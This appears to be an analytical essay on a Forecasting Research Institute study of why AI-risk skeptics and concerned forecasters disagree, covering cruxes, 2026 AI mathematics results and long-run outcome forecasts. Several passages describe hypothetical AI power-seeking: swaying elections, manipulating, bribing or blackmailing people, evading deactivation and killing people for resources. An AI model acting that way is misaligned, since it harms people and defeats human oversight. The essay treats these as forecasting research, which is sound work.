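Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, whose median forecast of AI-caused extinction had been 0.38%. The concerned group's question was about five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

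One explanation is that people defer to the views of their intellectual peers. Another is that they treat a change of mind as evidence, because if careful people have become more worried by 2030, something has probably happened to worry them. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though they cannot separate the two with their data. The second fits a remark by Gus, a skeptic, that the effect of the alignment researchers' views would depend on "why they are changing their mind".

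If the second explanation is right, these questions are proxies for developments that nobody has named, so we can learn little from them about which evidence would matter. Researchers could follow up by telling participants why the trusted people had changed their minds, then checking whether the change of mind still affected participants' own views.

The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. If at least three of the five say that their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 has halved, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would stay the same. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would keep the same forecast, and two would become less worried.

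A yes would therefore bring the groups much closer together. The crux counts as divergent because both groups think a no is more likely, and a no would make the concerned group more worried without changing most skeptics' forecasts. The median pair on this question were Riley, at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% after a yes and rise to 33.8% after a no, while Claire's would not change.

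On FRI's measure, Riley and Claire should expect their disagreement to grow by 10.33%. As with Blake and Yael, the result depends heavily on how their forecasts are weighted. Riley put the chance of a yes at 20% and Claire put it at 1%. Using only Riley's figure, the disagreement would hardly grow.

### Other warning signs and reassuring signs

The concerned group was most interested in progress on alignment. A theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work would cut the group's median forecast to 2%, its lowest after any event in the study. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would not change the skeptics' median forecast. The concerned group would choose the experts who judged whether one had been found, so a yes would partly mean that people it already trusted felt reassured.

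This group would also be reassured by a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, and still performed well on other tasks. Such a model would lower the median to 8%. The question also required "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that the model would behave this way. Several participants cared more about this requirement than about violence, because meeting it would suggest that researchers had come to understand language models much better.

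A war between major powers would raise the concerned group's median forecast the most, to 40%. The question counted only an officially declared war between two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia that lasted at least a year. Countries now seldom declare war formally, so even a serious conflict might not count.

The skeptics' second-ranked question was whether top superforecasters in 2030 will see at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The question follows from the skeptics' argument that extinction is hard to bring about. The concerned group's median forecast of existential risk from AI would be 25% either way.

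Power-seeking by AI systems was another warning sign for the skeptics. If an AI system deliberately swayed an election without human direction, their median forecast would rise to 1%, though they put the chance of such an event at only 0.3%. Their reassuring signs were mostly signs of delay in AI development. A fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would halve their forecast to 0.05%, and an enforced international pause of six months would lower it to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful only after 2100, and a slowdown would make them more confident in that timing.

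The two groups' top cruxes overlap more than the published ranking suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that only the questions about trusted people overlap, which is true when questions are ranked by raw value of information (VOI). If they were ranked by VOI as a percentage of the maximum possible score, the ARC Evals question would be second for the skeptics, at 0.90%, and in the concerned group's top five for 2030, at 1.35%.

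### Popular topics that would change few minds

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. At least half of those who answered in each group therefore expected to learn nothing from them about the risk by 2100. The six were:

- whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether the US government will require testing of AI systems before deployment
- whether AI will write both published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself
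- whether Democrats and Republicans will differ sharply on the priority of AI
- whether researchers will publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation
- whether 40% of a panel from other sciences will agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.

The widest gap on any near-term question was over mandatory testing, to which the concerned group gave a median probability of 80% and the skeptics 10%. Yet learning the answer would not change either group's median forecast for 2100. Large disagreements about the next few years can have little to do with the disagreement about extinction.

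More than half of each group saw no clear connection between economic growth and AI risk. Many also thought 4% growth would not be very surprising, and one pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

A question can score low even when its topic is important. Both groups cared whether AI systems would seek resources and resist interference, but Ume thought published examples would be easy to produce. The ARC Evals question covered a related danger and scored much higher, probably because it set a harder test.

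### The mathematics question

The clearest result so far is in mathematics. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems, the Collatz conjecture, or one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median estimate was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the skeptics. The skeptics gave the higher probability on only four of the 37 questions, including this one.

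AI first met this test on September 8, 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI settled the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce a point of infinite speed. Another AI model then translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, in 17 hours.

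On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is a Millennium problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

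The study counts an AI system as "responsible" for a solution only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that the key pieces came from prompting it, which leaves some room for argument. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that there is no human-readable paper, only about 17 million lines of code, so the panel would have to rely heavily on Alpöge's account of who contributed what.

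The Navier-Stokes proof is a stronger case because the agents worked autonomously. They built on a method from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but AI supplied the missing step. A dispute followed over whether OpenAI had benefited from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's work on related equations. The dispute affects who deserves credit but matters little to the forecasting question, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had also used AI. The question's condition appears to have been met, probably twice.

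Going by the study's forecasts, this should change few minds. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.8% if it did not. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. The question reached 0.29% of the maximum value of information (VOI) in the concerned group and zero among the skeptics. Both groups already expected AI to become highly capable this century, and solving the problem would not show that AI systems will seek power or that people will fail to control them.

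One reason to expect a larger effect is that participants spent about ten minutes on a question that covered a solution at any time before 2030. They may learn more about the speed of progress from two solutions within three months, more than three years before the deadline, than from the "yes" outcome they had imagined.

### What the record can settle by December 2026

Many of these questions can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. An early scorecard therefore favors whichever group gave the higher probabilities, and it provides little information about the events that would reassure people by not happening.

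The question of whether AI will be able to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030 is heading toward a yes. Both groups thought this likely (concerned 65%, skeptics 70%). The Riemann proof is about 1,700 times that long and passed its checks. It is an imperfect test, because Lean reports errors as it checks a proof, while mistakes in ordinary software can stay hidden for years. One success also doesn't establish reliability. The median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 0.12% whether or not AI gains this ability.

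The question about the five alignment researchers is slightly more likely to resolve no than yes. Soares was still arguing at Harvard in March 2026 that the danger is extreme, so a yes would probably require three of the other four. The question also gives no starting estimates, so it is unclear what figure each researcher would have to halve.

Other questions cannot be judged yet, for different reasons:

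- **Superforecasters' views:** FRI's question requires a new survey of the 2022 participants in 2030. An earlier survey could hint at the answer but could not settle it.
- **AI against superforecasters:** The test is a contest in 2030 on 100 questions, against the median forecast of a team of ten. The concerned group gave AI a 33% chance of winning and the skeptics gave it 19%. A victory on other questions in 2026 would not count.
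- **AI investment:** Heavy spending now would not rule out a yes, because a single year at or below a quarter of the 2021 level would be enough.
- **Required US testing:** A federal rule could come as late as 2029. The question does not specify which AI systems the rule must cover or how demanding the tests must be, so a narrow rule might also count.
- **Shutdown after power-seeking:** The list of qualifying behavior is broad and includes trying to manipulate people into acting on the system's behalf. The wording requires developers to disable the system after such behavior, but not because of it. Read literally, the routine retirement of an expensive model that had once misbehaved in this way could count.
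- **The ARC Evals question:** A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. Evidence of one or two is not enough, and the dispute over what counts as evading deactivation could decide the result.

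## Disagreement about the long run and about what counts as evidence

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists.

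FRI asked both groups when, if ever, AI will displace humans as the main force that shapes the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

These dates explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI taking charge is 55 years before 2100, and the skeptics' is 350 years after it. James, a skeptic, said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The dates are not forecasts of disaster, since some participants said that AI taking charge need not be bad.

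### Why the skeptics' dates are so far apart

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the skeptics' reasons in their written comments and three follow-up calls. One reason was that AI could do 95% of cognitive work and still need people for the rest. The skeptics compared this to self-driving cars, which were held back by rare situations long after they could handle ordinary traffic.

The skeptics also cited robotics, because they thought AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. According to Moravec's paradox, the movement and perception that come naturally to people are harder for computers than abstract reasoning. Two skeptics also expected that AI could learn only so much from text, and said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

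The skeptics also thought people might be slow to use powerful AI, or might refuse to. Their median forecast was a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely used, whether because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. Ash, a skeptic, added that anything AI invents, including weapons, would take time to deploy.

The concerned participants replied that AI doesn't need robots, because it can act through computer systems or people it bribes or blackmails. They thought extending and combining existing methods might be enough to produce dangerous AI, and that human-level AI would speed up research on its successors. But one of them, Quentin, said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was the delay in integrating AI into the economy.

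Such delays could easily explain a gap of decades, but not so easily one of centuries. A better explanation may be that many skeptics did not think AI would displace humans just because it could. They gave weight to futures in which AI remains a tool, people or other AI systems keep it under control, or humans and AI gradually merge. Rosenberg and colleagues say the question needs more research.

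### Severe outcomes over the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed everyone about a wider range of outcomes, six of which it counted as severe. In the table, "very low well-being" means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at 5.7.

| Severe outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
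| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population to less than half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

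The concerned group's probability of extinction caused by AI itself was hundreds of times as high as the skeptics', but the skeptics gave higher probabilities to very low well-being. As a rough guide, if the medians are added up, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'.

FRI then asked how likely at least one of the six was to happen in each of three periods. For the period before 2100, the medians were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the skeptics. For 2100 to 2200 they were 3% and 12%, and for 2200 to 3023 they were 1% and 20%. The concerned group saw most of the risk in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

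Rosenberg and colleagues' headline result is that the concerned group and the skeptics gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a severe outcome within a thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, also led with this result. The two figures come from a separate question about the chance that none of the six severe outcomes will happen in that time, to which the median answers were 60% and 70%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics, which makes the groups look almost identical. Medians of different questions don't have to add up to 100%, and the skeptics' four medians total 109.6%. The agreement is looser than the medians suggest, because about three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity worse odds than the median skeptic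 did.

FRI did not ask separately about extinction after 2100, so it is unclear how much of this agreement depends on milder outcomes. If the skeptics expected the same mix of outcomes after 2100 as before, they would put the chance of extinction over the whole thousand years at about 0.3%. Extinction could become a larger share of the mix as AI gains power, but the survey doesn't show whether the skeptics expected that.

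Whether the groups agree more about the broader outcomes also depends on how one measures agreement. The table below compares the survey's figures with the earlier ones for existential catastrophe and for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
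| More than 60% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the six within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

For this century, broader definitions reduce the ratio between the two groups' forecasts but increase the difference in percentage points. The forecasts are closer on both measures only for the thousand-year question.

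The survey also shows that skeptics could still be worried about AI. One of them, Gus, considered even a 1% risk high. The concerned group was more optimistic than the skeptics about the chance of a very good future with AI. Its median forecast was a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI will be in use and people in the median country will rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with the skeptics' 13.5%. The skeptics gave a 25.5% chance to a future with powerful AI and middling well-being, compared with the concerned group's 10%.

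### Explosive growth as good or bad news

The groups also differed sharply over whether world output will rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. Every concerned participant gave a probability of at least 15%, and no skeptic gave one above 11.2%.

The answer mattered more to the concerned group than the answer to any other question in the study, at 8.93% of the maximum value of information (VOI). For the skeptics, it was only 0.02%. But participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. In the concerned group, five would raise their forecast of catastrophe and six would lower it. Among the skeptics, five would raise theirs, two would lower it and four would leave it unchanged.

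Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, show how this could happen. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with explosive growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI able to produce such growth could probably also do great harm. Stella put it at 1% with explosive growth and 19.8% without it. FRI's rules didn't count production by AI outside human control as growth, so she reasoned that explosive growth would mean people had learned to control very capable systems. Without that rule, some of these answers might have been reversed.

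Settling the common debate about how likely AI is to cause explosive growth would probably not bring these groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should increase the median pair's disagreement by 5.34%.

### Whether AI systems would acquire deadly goals

Both groups thought that an AI system could acquire goals that lead to human extinction. They disagreed about how likely this is.

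The skeptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which require everyone to die. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that some other skeptics would find this high. Blake remarked that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that deception and violence use resources and are risky, so they may not be the best way for an AI system to get what it needs. One skeptic fully expected superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have broadly human values because it would learn from human data.

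The concerned participants replied that an AI system doesn't have to hate people to kill them. It might do so to get the resources they use or to stop them from retaliating. Stella doubted that training on human data would guarantee human values, because a system can imitate people's behavior in training without sharing the thinking behind it. It might act very differently in a new situation, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. Stella also argued that even if most developers build systems with limited goals, someone will eventually build one without such limits, and the safer systems may be too restricted to stop it.

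The number of possible goals is weak evidence either way, because systems with very different goals could all have reason to seize the same resources. The skeptics' argument about the drawbacks of killing everyone is better, because it addresses whether that would be a sensible way to get those resources. It also applies to most of what the concerned group feared, since in the survey that group gave a median of 12% to AI causing extinction intentionally and only 3% to extinction as an accident or side effect.

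### Default success and default failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, named the two groups' opposite starting assumptions "default-success" and "default-failure". A forecaster who assumes default-success, as the skeptics did, multiplies the probabilities of the events that extinction requires. One who assumes default-failure multiplies the probabilities of the events that survival requires.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether a forecaster lists the events required for extinction or those required for survival. If extinction requires four events, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%, close to the skeptics' median. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 93% chance, the risk is about 25%, the concerned group's initial median. Neither set of assumptions seems extreme. Both methods can mislead, because there may be other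 routes to extinction and other ways to survive.

The skeptics based their case on how often plausible theories about the future turn out wrong. Blake thought theories usually fail in reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Stella, who was in the concerned group, acknowledged that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. Skeptics added that societies change slowly, and that people respond to danger and are widely scattered. James compared humanity to an immune system that would react to early harm. Ike, another skeptic, noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at a subsistence level.

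The concerned group denied that its case needs a long chain of events. In Wesley's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it had that goal, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what its goals would be. On this view, historical base rates are a poor guide because people have never lived alongside anything more intelligent than themselves. The closest precedent may be the arrival of humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents. These participants also took little comfort from regulation. Riley pointed out that it usually comes years after the first problems appear, and that nuclear weapons have spread despite efforts to stop them.

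In a call with Wesley, Blake said that current safeguards did not seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, but put the risk at only about one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how these views were consistent. The FRI moderator suggested that Blake was giving most of the probability to futures nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people would be fine in 99% of those futures, since most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms contain no humans.

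Wesley's question was a good one, and Blake had no clear answer. But random atoms are a poor starting point, because the future begins with eight billion people who want to survive. It is better to compare humanity's long record of survival with the record of species that met a more intelligent rival. Wesley remarked elsewhere that nobody should start out extremely confident when precedents conflict like this, which is a stronger objection to a forecast of one in a million than to one of 25%.

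James raised another complication, a "warning paradox". Their forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried and were working on the problem. If everyone found the forecast reassuring and stopped that work, one reason for the low forecast would disappear.

### The same dispute in podcast interviews

A much larger set of arguments provides a partial check on these findings. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and classified them as facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs or values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where each pair first diverged.

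On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments had contradictory conclusions. Causal beliefs accounted for 40.1% of the underlying disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises. Values accounted for only 11.1%. Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can understand and control, while pessimists see it as a complex system whose behavior people cannot always foresee.

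One of their examples closely resembles the debate in FRI's study. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Koçak and colleagues cite FRI's project as independent evidence that such disagreements are not mainly about morality. The two studies are consistent, but FRI asked for probabilities, so moral disagreement had little chance to appear. Koçak and colleagues' podcast analysis has no category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. If one guest trusts theory and another trusts base rates, the analysis would probably classify their disagreement as one about causes or forecasts. It therefore can't test Rosenberg and colleagues' suggestion that the groups' differences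 go beyond AI.

### Whose forecasts the record favors

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament had resolved. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

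The experts predicted AI progress more accurately, though both groups underestimated it. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
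| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is limited evidence against the skeptics' expectation of slow progress, because the four results are closely related and are more like one large surprise than four separate ones. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

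Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Assuming slow change thus worked well on many questions but badly on AI.

The comparison is also indirect. FRI recruited the concerned group separately, so the tournament experts' record on AI doesn't show how accurate the concerned participants were.

Even a clear winner on these questions would not show whose forecasts for 2100 are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Much of the dispute is about AI's goals and how people will respond, which benchmark scores don't measure. Faster progress weakens the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, but they already expected powerful AI by then.

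The time spans are also very different. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others, who found that experts can beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question, though they are much less accurate than over periods of up to two years.

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about who was right. Someone who now gives equal credence to the skeptics' final median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% should raise their credence in the skeptics' figure only from 50% to about 56%, because the concerned group's figure implies an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe.
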